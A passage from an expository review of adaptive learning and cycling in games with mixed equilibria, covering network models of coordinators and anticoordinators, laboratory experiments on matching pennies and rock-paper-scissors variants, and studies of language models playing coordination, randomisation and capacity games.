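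The two findings are compatible because the 42-person cycle depends on the thresholds being only one person apart. If every group and every limit is ten times larger, seventy people always choose A, and the anticoordinators with a limit of 90 join until there are 91 A-players. The coordinators who need 100 others never move, and play stops. The theorem does not specify how large a population has to be, and it may have to be very large if the thresholds of the two kinds are very close together.

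### Cycles that survive in large networks

The argument about the line requires everyone to react to the same total. On a network, coordinators and anticoordinators may have different mixes of friends, so we have to track the share of each group at the Harbour separately. These two shares are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and such a point can move in a cycle.

Cao, Sánchez and Zhang derive approximate equations for the two shares. Let $h_{CA}$ be the probability that a randomly chosen friend of a coordinator is an anticoordinator, and define $h_{AC}$, $h_{CC}$ and $h_{AA}$ in the same way. If the equations have a rest point at which both kinds are split between the cafés, play circles it indefinitely when

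$$h_{CA}\, h_{AC} > h_{CC}\, h_{AA} \quad \text{and} \quad h_{CC} > h_{AA}$$

Roughly, links among coordinators amplify any imbalance, links among anticoordinators dampen it, and mixed links make coordinators chase anticoordinators, who move away from them. Cycles last if chasing dominates and amplification is stronger than damping. If the first inequality is reversed, play tends to settle with all the coordinators at one café. When friendships form regardless of type, the two products in the first inequality are equal, so lasting cycles need more mixed links than chance would produce. Large populations like those Aghaeeyan and Ramazi study lie exactly on the boundary where the products are equal.

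The equations are based on averages, but their predictions matched simulated networks of 1,000 people, with an average of 16 friends each, fairly closely. The match was poorer when personal thresholds varied widely or the parameters were near a boundary between two kinds of behaviour.

Suppose people see only a random selection of their friends each time. For an equilibrium to hold whichever friends they see, each coordinator must agree with all her friends and each anticoordinator must differ from all of hers. This much stricter condition rules out any friendship between a coordinator and an anticoordinator. Without such an equilibrium, play never settles, but its long-run frequencies converge and no longer depend on the starting profile.

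### People who copy the successful

Some people imitate whoever is doing best instead of following the majority or the minority. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (Le, Rajaee and Ramazi, 2022) adds such imitators to a population of coordinators and anticoordinators, in which everyone chooses between cooperating and defecting. The population may have no equilibrium, one or several, and it may fluctuate forever even when an equilibrium exists.

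An example with 75 people, 20 of them imitators, has four equilibria. In three of them, the imitators all make the same choice. In the fourth, 15 imitators cooperate and 5 defect, for a total of 30 cooperators. This equilibrium exists only because the highest payoff among cooperators and the highest among defectors are both exactly 45. If one more imitator cooperates, the highest cooperator payoff rises to 48.7 and the other imitators start to cooperate. If one fewer does, it falls to 41.3 and the rest start to defect. Le and colleagues prove that, in general, only equilibria in which the imitators all cooperate or all defect are likely to be stable.

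### Anticoordinators as a source of social change

A crowd of coordinators settles easily, but it can stay at a convention long after people have stopped liking it. Suppose everyone is at the Harbour when the Terrace becomes the better café. Coordinators will move to the Terrace only if more than a quarter of the others are there. Anticoordinators go there first, to be different. If they make up 20% of the crowd, the coordinators stay at the Harbour. If they make up 30%, the coordinators all move and the anticoordinators return to the Harbour to get away from them, so the 70% who are coordinators get the café they prefer. If anticoordinators make up 45%, the coordinators move too, but only 55% of the crowd ends up at the better café. The best share of anticoordinators is therefore just above the quarter needed to make the coordinators move.

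Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, find the same pattern in a richer model. People choose between two options with probabilities that depend on their preferences and on what their network neighbours do. In one set of simulations, 2,000 people were evenly split over which option they preferred. With few anticoordinators, the population stayed with whichever option had been more common at the start, so many people acted against their preferences. As the share of anticoordinators rose, the match between choices and preferences improved sharply around a critical value.

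The population needed only about a fifth as many anticoordinators when they were the people with the most links. In a second set of simulations, everyone's preference shifted slowly from one option to the other, as it might when a new technology becomes cheaper. Strong pressure to conform could keep a population on the old option, but anticoordinators switched first and brought the others along. Adding anticoordinators beyond an optimal share lowered the population's satisfaction.

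When preferences swung back and forth, central anticoordinators switched to the new option before it became the better one. The coordinators around them then adapted sooner and earned more, but the anticoordinators earned less the more central they were.

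## Laboratory experiments with people

To test whether people cycle in the same games as adaptive rules, which are models of behaviour, economists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to repeatedly play games whose only equilibrium is mixed.

Experimenters see the actions people choose but not the probabilities behind them. They can easily check whether each action's overall frequency matches equilibrium. A stricter check is to look for patterns over time. If people randomise independently with fixed probabilities, neither a player's last choice nor her opponent's helps to predict her next one. In Barry O'Neill's well-known 1987 experiment on a zero-sum card game, subjects' average frequencies were close to equilibrium. But when James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990, they found that choices depended on earlier rounds. Later experiments have mostly found the same two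 results.

### Matching pennies in the laboratory

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, had two groups of ten pairs play the game repeatedly. Only one group received information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. In the other group, players' past experience with heads and tails affected what they did next. The informed players' choices were considerably closer to independent random draws, perhaps because people take more care to hide patterns in their play when they know an opponent can see their record. *Random Actions in Experimental Zero-Sum Games* (You, 2021) found that most student players departed from independent equilibrium play, even in matching pennies.

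Practice and high stakes may help people play closer to equilibrium. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players' serves came closer to equilibrium than laboratory play usually does. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional sportsmen also came closer in the laboratory, but Steven Levitt and colleagues found in similar experiments that professionals did no better than students.

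In ordinary matching pennies, each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each option half the time, which people might do without any strategic thought. Changing one payoff gives a harder test of equilibrium. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran this test in 2001 with subjects who played only once. In the friends' terms, Ana earned 80 and Ben 40 if they met, and Ana earned 40 and Ben 80 if they didn't. About half the subjects in each role chose each café, as in equilibrium. Goeree and Holt then raised Ana's payoff for a meeting at the Harbour to 320. Her equilibrium probability of going there stays at ½, because it depends only on Ben's payoffs, while his falls to ⅛. In the experiment, 96% of subjects in Ana's role went to the Harbour, and 16% of those in Ben's role did. When the payoff was 44 instead, only 8% of subjects in Ana's role went there. Subjects in Ben's role chose roughly as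 equilibrium predicts, but those in Ana's role responded to their own payoffs.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, explains the direction of this effect. In a QRE, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and correctly anticipate how likely the others are to choose each action. Noise pushes Ben's probability of going to the Harbour up from ⅛ towards ½. The Harbour then gives Ana a higher expected payoff than the Terrace, so she goes there more than half the time. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so larger stakes should bring play closer to Nash equilibrium.

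Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, varied the payoff scale in larger zero-sum games, with four or six actions per player, and still found substantial departures from equilibrium. The rule that best fitted their subjects' choices gave each action a weight that depended on its average past payoff relative to the others.

### Why an average can settle while play cycles

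Cycles and equilibrium-like averages also occur together in experimental markets. When sellers compete on price, they may undercut one another until prices are so low that one of them does better by raising its price sharply, and then the undercutting starts again. Several research groups found that average prices in such experiments were close to a mixed equilibrium, although this equilibrium is unstable according to learning theory. When Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Florian Wagener re-examined the data from one of these experiments in 2005, they found clear price cycles. Benaïm and colleagues developed the TASP, the time average of the Shapley polygon, partly to explain how prices can cycle and still average close to the equilibrium.

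Their explanation depends on how people remember. Suppose members of a large population meet at random to play rock-paper-scissors, where a win gives 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. Everyone best-responds to the same belief about how common each action is. A loss gives 90 less than a tie and a win only 30 more, and this imbalance makes the cycle grow until it reaches a Shapley polygon, here a triangle.

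At one corner of the triangle, the belief is 3/13 rock, 9/13 paper and 1/13 scissors. Paper and scissors both have an expected payoff of 90 against this mixture, so everyone is about to switch from paper to scissors. They then play scissors until rock becomes as good as scissors, which happens when the belief is 1/13 rock, 3/13 paper and 9/13 scissors. During this run, the weight on all earlier play must fall to a third of its starting value.

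- **Full memory.** If all rounds count equally and t rounds have passed, the old rounds make up a third of the history only after 2t more. Each run therefore lasts twice as long as the whole history before it, and the average frequencies swing for ever.
- **Fading memory.** Suppose each round counts only 0.8 times as much as the one after it. After n rounds, the weight on the old history is 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below a third at n = 5. Every run lasts five rounds, whether it is the tenth or the thousandth.

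With runs of constant length, the average converges, as in matching pennies, although the population never stops cycling. As memory fades more slowly, the steps become smaller and the average approaches the average over one trip round the polygon, the TASP. Benaïm and colleagues prove this for a class of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, and also for noisy players as the noise goes to zero.

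In the symmetric example, the three sides take equally long, so the TASP puts a third on each action, the same as the equilibrium. With lopsided payoffs, the two differ, but often only slightly, so an experimenter who looks only at averages could easily conclude that subjects had learned the equilibrium.

### A stable and an unstable game

*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006) compares two games with three actions. In the stable game, one player is a coordinator and the other an anticoordinator. Rescaling the payoffs makes this game zero-sum, so noisy fictitious play should converge. In the unstable game, both players have the anticoordinator's payoffs. Each earns the most by being one action ahead of the other, less by being one behind, and nothing by matching. If people respond sharply enough to payoffs, their play should move away from the equilibrium of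 this game.

The subjects, 128 students in Montreal, played 100 rounds in fixed pairs. They saw the full history of play but only their own payoffs, which made collusion harder. A second version of each game had payoffs about 1.8 times as high. The higher payoffs matter because, if players were only as sensitive to payoffs as in earlier experiments, the unstable game might have been stable at the lower payoffs.

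Average play settled after about 25 rounds in both games. In the unstable game, the equilibrium frequencies are 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. Subjects played the three actions with frequencies 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35 when pay was low, and 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34 when it was high. These are nearer to the TASP of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 than to the equilibrium. But the TASP and the equilibrium differ by at most about 0.03 on any action, which is too little to distinguish them using averages over a few dozen subjects.

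The order of play was not random. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins measured how much more often players chose an action when it was the best response to their opponent's last move. In the unstable game the increase was 8 to 15 percentage points, so there were cycles. But the increase was 6 to 20 points in the stable game, where cycles should have died out. This suggests that people tend to choose the best response to their opponent's last move whether or not the game is stable.

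Changes over time fit learning theory better. In the high-paid unstable game, the two players chose the same action in 32% of the first 50 rounds and 21% of the last 50. Independent players at equilibrium would do so in 34% of rounds, while players following the six-profile cycle of best responses never would. In the high-paid stable game, the dependence between the two players' choices weakened. The other two versions showed smaller changes. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins conclude that noise and short memory can explain why the two games looked more alike in the laboratory than the theory predicts.

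### The Dumb game

A cleaner test needs a game in which the TASP is far from equilibrium. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, obtained one by adding a fourth action, Dumb, to the rock-paper-scissors game just described. The table gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
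| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Dumb is so named because it is never the best response to a single action. Yet in the only equilibrium, (1, 1, 1, 3)/6, players choose it half the time. A stable version of the game, in which a win pays 150 and a tie 60, has the same equilibrium. Fictitious play converges to that equilibrium in the stable game, but in the unstable game it approaches the triangle, where nobody chooses Dumb. The frequency of Dumb should therefore be ½ in both games if people play Nash equilibrium, but ½ in the stable game and 0 in the unstable game if they learn by fictitious play without noise.

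The experiment had 144 subjects in 12 sessions, three for each combination of game and pay level. In each session, 12 people played 80 rounds, with partners redrawn at random every round. Before each round, they stated how likely they thought each action was, and earned a little for accuracy. After each round, they saw what all 12 had chosen. One hundred points were worth $5 in the high-paid sessions and $2 in the others.

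| | Frequency of Dumb |
|---|---|
| Unstable game, high pay | 26% |
| Unstable game, low pay | 37% |
| Stable game, high pay | 38% |
| Stable game, low pay | 42% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 25% to 50%, higher with high pay |
| TASP, unstable game only | 0% |

People chose Dumb least often where learning theory predicts, and higher pay widened the difference between the games. Neither Nash equilibrium nor QRE predicts this. For a given sensitivity to payoffs, QRE predicts that Dumb will be equally common in both games and that higher pay will make it more common, but it became less common. Still, 26% is far from zero, and Dumb tended to become more common over time in all four treatments. Higher pay also made Dumb less common in the stable game, where learning theory predicts the opposite, though that drop was not statistically significant. The drop in the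 unstable game was only borderline significant.

The payoffs explain why Dumb did not disappear. If a share d of the population chooses Dumb and the others divide evenly among the remaining actions, Dumb earns 90(1 − d) and each of the others earns 70(1 − d) + 20d. Dumb therefore earns more whenever d is below ½, in both games. Below that share, Dumb is a bad choice only if play swings so widely among rock, paper and scissors that the best of them earns much more than their average. The subjects' choices never swung that widely for long. After round 22, Dumb was the best response to the average play so far in all six unstable sessions.

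Cycles that wide require people to respond strongly to payoffs, and these subjects did not. The unstable game has a cycle only if λ is above about 0.17 per point. At that value, an action that pays 10 points more is about five times as likely to be chosen as the other. Cason and colleagues estimated an average λ of at most 0.07, which makes the better action at most about twice as likely. With λ that low, the theory predicts that both games converge to the same noisy equilibrium, so it does not explain the difference they found. Even with a low λ, though, simulated groups of 12 that played for 80 rounds chose Dumb somewhat less often in the unstable game, which may explain part of the difference.

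The subjects also did not learn quite as the TASP assumes. When Cason and colleagues fitted a general learning model to the choices, they found that people reacted to the payoffs they had received and almost ignored what other actions would have earned. The stated beliefs of 92 of the 144 subjects fitted best with a memory that does not fade, although the TASP relies on fading memory.

One result does look like continued cycling. In three of the treatments, the subjects' stated beliefs changed from round to round by an average of about 24% less in the second half of the session than in the first. In the high-paid unstable game, they changed by only 2% less.

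### Cycles in continuous time

When small groups choose in rounds, random variation could hide a modest cycle. If eight people each choose an action with probability ⅓, the share who choose it typically differs from ⅓ by about 0.17 in any round. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions of rock-paper-scissors, each with eight players and 100 rounds, using three versions of the game. Play was further from equilibrium than chance would explain only in the most unstable version, and they reported no cycles.

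Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, removed much of this noise by letting people adjust continuously and choose mixtures. Each of eight players clicked on a point in a triangle, with one action at each corner, and played against the average mixture of the other seven. A colour map on the triangle showed what every mixture would currently earn, so nobody had to calculate payoffs. In the "slow" treatment, a player's mixture moved steadily towards the chosen point, taking ten seconds to travel from one corner to another, while in the "instant" treatment it jumped there at once. Two other treatments used 20 rounds of nine seconds each, one with pure choices and the other with mixed choices.

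The games were again one stable and one unstable version of rock-paper-scissors, with the same equilibrium of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). A tie pays 60 in the unstable version, almost as much as a win, but only 36 in the stable one. The unstable game's TASP is (0.24, 0.31, 0.45), and players on the cycle would average 51.1 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 48. A third game swapped two actions of the unstable one, so that cycles should run the other way. It was used only in the slow treatment, which made nine combinations of game and treatment. Eleven groups each played 25 periods of three minutes, and six groups played each combination.

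Cycles were clear in the slow treatment. In typical periods, the group's average mixture went round the equilibrium about ten times in the unstable game, and about eleven times in the opposite direction when two actions changed places. The reversal is strong evidence that people were responding to payoffs, because cycles caused by habit or a quirk of the display would not have changed direction with the game. Each cycle took about 18 seconds, but visiting all three corners takes at least 30, so the cycles were smaller than the largest the software allowed. They were also wider in the unstable game than in the stable one. The TASP predicted average play better than the equilibrium where the two differed, and the equilibrium predicted it better than an equal split between the actions.

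The cycles in the stable game persisted, although in theory they should have died out. A typical period had about a dozen, many less than 0.1 from the equilibrium but some as far as 0.2. Cason and colleagues show that cycles can persist even in a stable game if players adjust in large enough steps, for the same reason that simultaneous steps in matching pennies spiral outwards. This explanation is less convincing because the cycles persisted not only in the treatments with rounds but also in the slow treatment, which has the smallest steps of the four.

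In the treatments with rounds, Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none. They detected cycles by drawing a line out from the equilibrium and counting how often the group's mixture crossed it in each direction. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, argue that this procedure contained two mathematical mistakes. After correcting them and trying lines throughout the triangle, they found significant cycles in the treatments with rounds too. In 2014, Wang, Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou also reported slow but persistent cycles among 360 students who played rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds in groups of six. Earlier reports of no cycles in discrete time were therefore probably due more to noise and the choice of measure than to a real absence of cycles.

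### Three players and what they could observe

In Jordan's three-player game, average frequencies don't distinguish cycling from equilibrium play. For learners whose memory fades, the six runs of the cycle last equally long, so each friend spends half the time at each café, as at equilibrium. The joint choices do differ. All three friends meet in a quarter of the rounds at equilibrium, where each chooses independently with equal odds, but they never all meet on the cycle.

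Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000), in *An experimental study of information and mixed-strategy play*, ran this game in the laboratory. They could not reject the hypothesis that subjects played the equilibrium when everyone saw all past actions and knew everybody's payoffs, but they did reject it when subjects lacked complete information about payoffs. In a companion article, *Learning to Be Unpredictable*, Mukherji and Runkle (2000) explain what this result means for the theory of sophisticated Bayesian learning, in which players start with beliefs about one another's payoffs, play the equilibrium that fits those beliefs, and revise the beliefs after seeing what the others do. Such players would eventually reach equilibrium from observed actions alone, but the subjects apparently could not infer the missing payoffs this way.

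An earlier account of the experiment, *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games* (Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe, 1994), reached a different conclusion. It found that average play was consistent with equilibrium when people could see everybody's actions, even if they did not know the others' payoffs. Average play was inconsistent with equilibrium only when subjects could not fully observe play and did not know all the payoffs. In both accounts, people with full information looked like equilibrium players, but the effect of payoff information alone is less certain than the published article suggests.

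If the published result is right, it fits the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell, which limits players who do not use the others' payoffs. But it does not show that the informed subjects learned the equilibrium. Someone who sees the whole payoff table may notice that heads and tails are interchangeable and choose at random from the first round. The unequal payoffs that Kleinberg and colleagues studied would make a better test, because players then no longer choose heads and tails with equal probability at equilibrium, and the friends earn far more on the cycle than at equilibrium.

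## Language models as players

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers have a model play a game by describing the rules and payoffs in words and asking for a choice. In a repeated game, they also give it a record of earlier rounds. The model's parameters don't change during play, so it can learn about an opponent only from this record. An experiment without a record can show how models choose, but not whether their play converges.

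Language models also allow a match that nobody can arrange with people, in which the same player sits on both sides.

### One round against a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves. Two were commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other eleven were smaller, downloadable models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families. Each copy saw the payoff table, read that the other player was running the same model, and stated a probability for each action. The copies could not exchange messages.

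Each game's score depends on the joint payoff, with 0 for the lowest-paying symmetric equilibrium, 1 for the best joint outcome and −1 for the worst. In the friends' both-match and both-mismatch games, the score is their average payoff, because two players who toss coins earn 0 on average. Matching pennies served only as a control and received no score, because it is zero-sum.

Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, including pure matching and pure mismatching. Several of the smaller models scored above 0 at matching but far below 0 at mismatching, where Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5. In the both-mismatch game, a score of −0.5 means the copies end up at the same café three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if each tossed a coin.

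Arithmetic explains much of this contrast. Suppose two copies each independently go to the Harbour with probability p. They choose the same café with probability p² + (1−p)², which is never below ½, and different cafés with probability 2p(1−p), which is never above ½. If p is 0.9, they match 82% of the time and differ 18%. Any leaning towards one option, justified or not, makes the copies more likely to match and less likely to differ.

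By the same arithmetic, two copies in identical positions can never score above 0 at mismatching, so GPT-5.6 must have used some difference between them. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but in their protocol one copy plays as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. If the prompt gave these numbers, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would solve the game.

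Sinishaw and colleagues interpret their results through superrationality, an idea that Douglas Hofstadter popularised in 1983. A player who knows that the other reasons exactly as she does can predict the other's choice by examining her own. This helps her choose the same action as the other player, but gives her no way to choose a different one. The scores are consistent with this account but do not establish it. Every model was told that it was facing a copy, so the experiment cannot distinguish reasoning about a copy from a shared tendency to choose the same action.

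Some evidence suggests that language models tend to favor the same answers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from two human experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, in which players try to choose the same answer as a stranger. People do this by finding a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The models often matched at least as well as people, but they did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, partly because some of the focal points there depended on culture. Models from the same family matched one another more often.

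Longer reasoning did not help the models match, although one would expect it to if they matched by thinking about the other player. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in a shuffled list.

Predicting a copy does not help even with matching unless the copies already lean toward the same option. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), some identical agents had to choose the same target from several that stood out equally. Those that tried to predict one another chose different targets, because each was as unsure of the others' choices as of its own.

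Identical players need something that makes them different in order to mismatch. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a solution for learning programs that share one policy. Each program draws a string of random bits, and they exchange the strings once and use them to put themselves in order. Ana and Ben could agree that whoever draws the higher number goes to the Harbour. With ten bits each, they would draw the same number about once in 1,024 tries.

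### Matching over several rounds

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play ten-round games in which players could see all earlier rounds. One game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to match but prefer different places. In the friends' version, Ana earns 10 and Ben 7 if they meet at the Harbour, the payoffs are reversed at the Terrace, and both earn nothing if they miss each other.

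People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. The two therefore made the same choice in half the rounds, and GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round. It would have averaged 8.5 by matching the program every time.

GPT-4 could nevertheless forecast the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it viewed the game as an outside observer. When the prompt required a forecast before each choice, GPT-4 alternated from round 5. In an experiment with 195 people, participants coordinated more often with the version that forecast first. The models in this study are now several generations old.

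*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the last rounds, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

The broadest comparison is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games of five to twenty rounds each. Coordination rates fell in a fairly narrow range, from 0.62 to 0.85.

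The same models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Across model generations, cooperation fell at OpenAI, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose at Google, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Which company trained a model therefore seems to affect its willingness to give up a gain more than its skill at matching.

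In Affonso's results, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds but never in the tenth and final round. This drop has no counterpart in best-response updating or fictitious play, which depend only on past play. A model that is given the game's length can also base its choice on how many rounds remain.

Because stable averages can hide unstable play, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) followed individual sequences of choices in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They paired copies of four small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B) for ten rounds. Qwen changed its action from one round to the next 94% of the time and Granite 92%, while the other two averaged about 35%. A player who randomises independently with fixed probabilities changes at most half the time on average.

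One of their games, Snowdrift, rewards players for choosing different actions. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Each earns 3 if both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, the shoveller earns 1 and the other earns 5. Without messages, both Qwen copies switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 88% of those pairs, the copies switched in step, both shovelling in one round and both staying in their cars in the next, so each averaged 1.5 per round. If they had alternated out of step, each would have averaged 3.

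Qwen's flip came from a habit of alternating, not from a response to payoffs, although it looks like the two-round flip of anticoordinators who all best-respond at once. Qwen did the same in a game called Harmony, where one action pays more whatever the other player does. Both copies alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs.

Lorè and colleagues then let each copy send one non-binding sentence before every choice. Averaged over all models, games and framings, the rate of switching fell from 64% to 19%, and pairs cooperated with each other more often. In Snowdrift, mutual cooperation means that both drivers shovel. This is not an equilibrium, because either would earn more by staying in the car, so play can become steadier without getting closer to equilibrium.

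Ten rounds are enough to reveal a cycle that repeats every two rounds, but not a slow one. In Shapley's game, for example, fictitious play takes 45 rounds to complete its first cycle.

### Deciding to randomise, and doing it

Matching pennies requires players to be unpredictable. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) first gave models an easier task, which was to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it gave that answer in 2% of calls. All eight models they tested almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Raising Gemini's temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, had almost no effect.

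Yang and Zhang also used a lopsided version of matching pennies. The coordinator wins or loses $1.50 when she picks heads and $1.00 when she picks tails, so she should pick heads 40% of the time. The models could work out this strategy but did not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again behaved like a switch, while the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed more complicated patterns that were also wrong. An opponent who knew about the switch could win nearly every time. When Yang and Zhang asked for a solution in code, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote programs that produced the right frequencies.

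These calls were independent, so they do not show whether play converges, but a variation suggests how a record of past play might affect the models. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one call and specified a 49% probability for "1". The first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The models were using the second answer to correct the frequency, which made it as predictable as the first.

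Regular alternation also produces the equilibrium frequencies, which may reconcile their results with Affonso's report that models come close to the mixed equilibrium in repeated matching pennies.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round both choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster one wins a point. If your opponent runs his horses in random order, each of yours is equally likely to meet any of his, so every order earns you the same number of points on average. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to randomise. Before each choice, the system offered each model a randomly drawn horse, which it could run or ignore.

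Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini mostly followed their own plans, whatever the prompt. Doubao kept running its fastest horses early and did not adapt over ten consecutive tournaments against the same opponent. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to accept the random horse when they played one another and the prompt stated that randomising was the equilibrium. Against the weaker models, they chose deliberately and exploited the patterns they found. This is sensible because randomising protects a player from exploitation but does not take advantage of a predictable opponent.

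### Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against one another and themselves. A win with rock scored 4 points and any other win scored 3, so the equilibrium was to play rock ¼ of the time, paper ½ and scissors ¼. The models instead chose the three actions about equally often, as people did in the original experiment. Against an opponent who does this, always choosing rock would average 2⅓ points a round, compared with 2 at equilibrium.

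This is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues print ranks a win above a tie and a tie above a loss, but does not give the payoffs. The models had to learn from the results that rock earned an extra reward, and until they did, playing each move equally often was sensible.

The order of choices is more informative. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next choice depended significantly on the last result, compared with 36 of 90 people. After a loss, many models switched to the action that their last one beats, for example from rock to scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a rigid habit, but it is also the best response to the opponent's last move, since a player who lost with rock was facing paper, which scissors beats.

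They then matched each model with two programs that followed fixed patterns 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The table gives the average wins minus losses over 50 rounds.

| Program's pattern | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| After a win, repeat. After a loss, choose what beats its last action | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| After a win, choose what its last action beats. After a loss, repeat | +6.4 | −6.4 |

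The models' habit explains both results. Suppose a model loses with rock against paper and switches to scissors. The first program usually repeats paper and loses, while the second usually moves to rock and wins again. If the model and the second program continue this way, the model keeps losing. On average, DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind the second program, and Claude 3.7 was the only model to finish ahead, by less than one win. Each model's figure averages only three matches. Still, a 50-round record was enough for people to adapt to the program, though most of the models did not adapt.

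### Competing for limited capacity

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put three or four models in a small version of the El Farol problem. In each round, every agent either requests a unit of a shared resource or stays away. If there are enough units for all the requests, agents that made a request earn 1 and the others lose 1. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. Agents saw recent attendance and their own results, and played for 30 to 100 rounds, the longest runs among these experiments. Each agent's prompt also gave it a personality, such as cautious, optimistic or neutral.

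From 43 runs with 154 agents in all, a clustering method produced three groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Requests that were part of an overload, as a share of all rounds | Longest run without a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

Mori and Johnson describe these groups as emergent "tribes", but the prompts account for part of the pattern. The conservative group included 58% of the agents with a cautious prompt, and the opportunistic group included 73% of those with an optimistic prompt. The longest runs without a unit are also hard to compare, because some games lasted only 30 rounds.

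With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If every agent requested a unit with probability ½, they would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds.

That baseline is a standard of safety, but the agents' instructions were to maximise their own payoffs. An agent does better by making a request if at most one of the other three does, and by staying away if all three do. If every agent makes a request with probability p, the two are equally attractive when

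$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At this mixed equilibrium, there is an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models thus did about as well as equilibrium players, and only the larger ones were clearly worse.

Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with larger and smaller models also differed in personalities and exploration methods, so size may not be the cause. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-agent games in the aggressive group, and an overload in those games takes at least three requests. If these games were the runs with 72.5% overload, the 19 agents alone would push the group's average in the fourth column above 24%, but the reported average is 21%.

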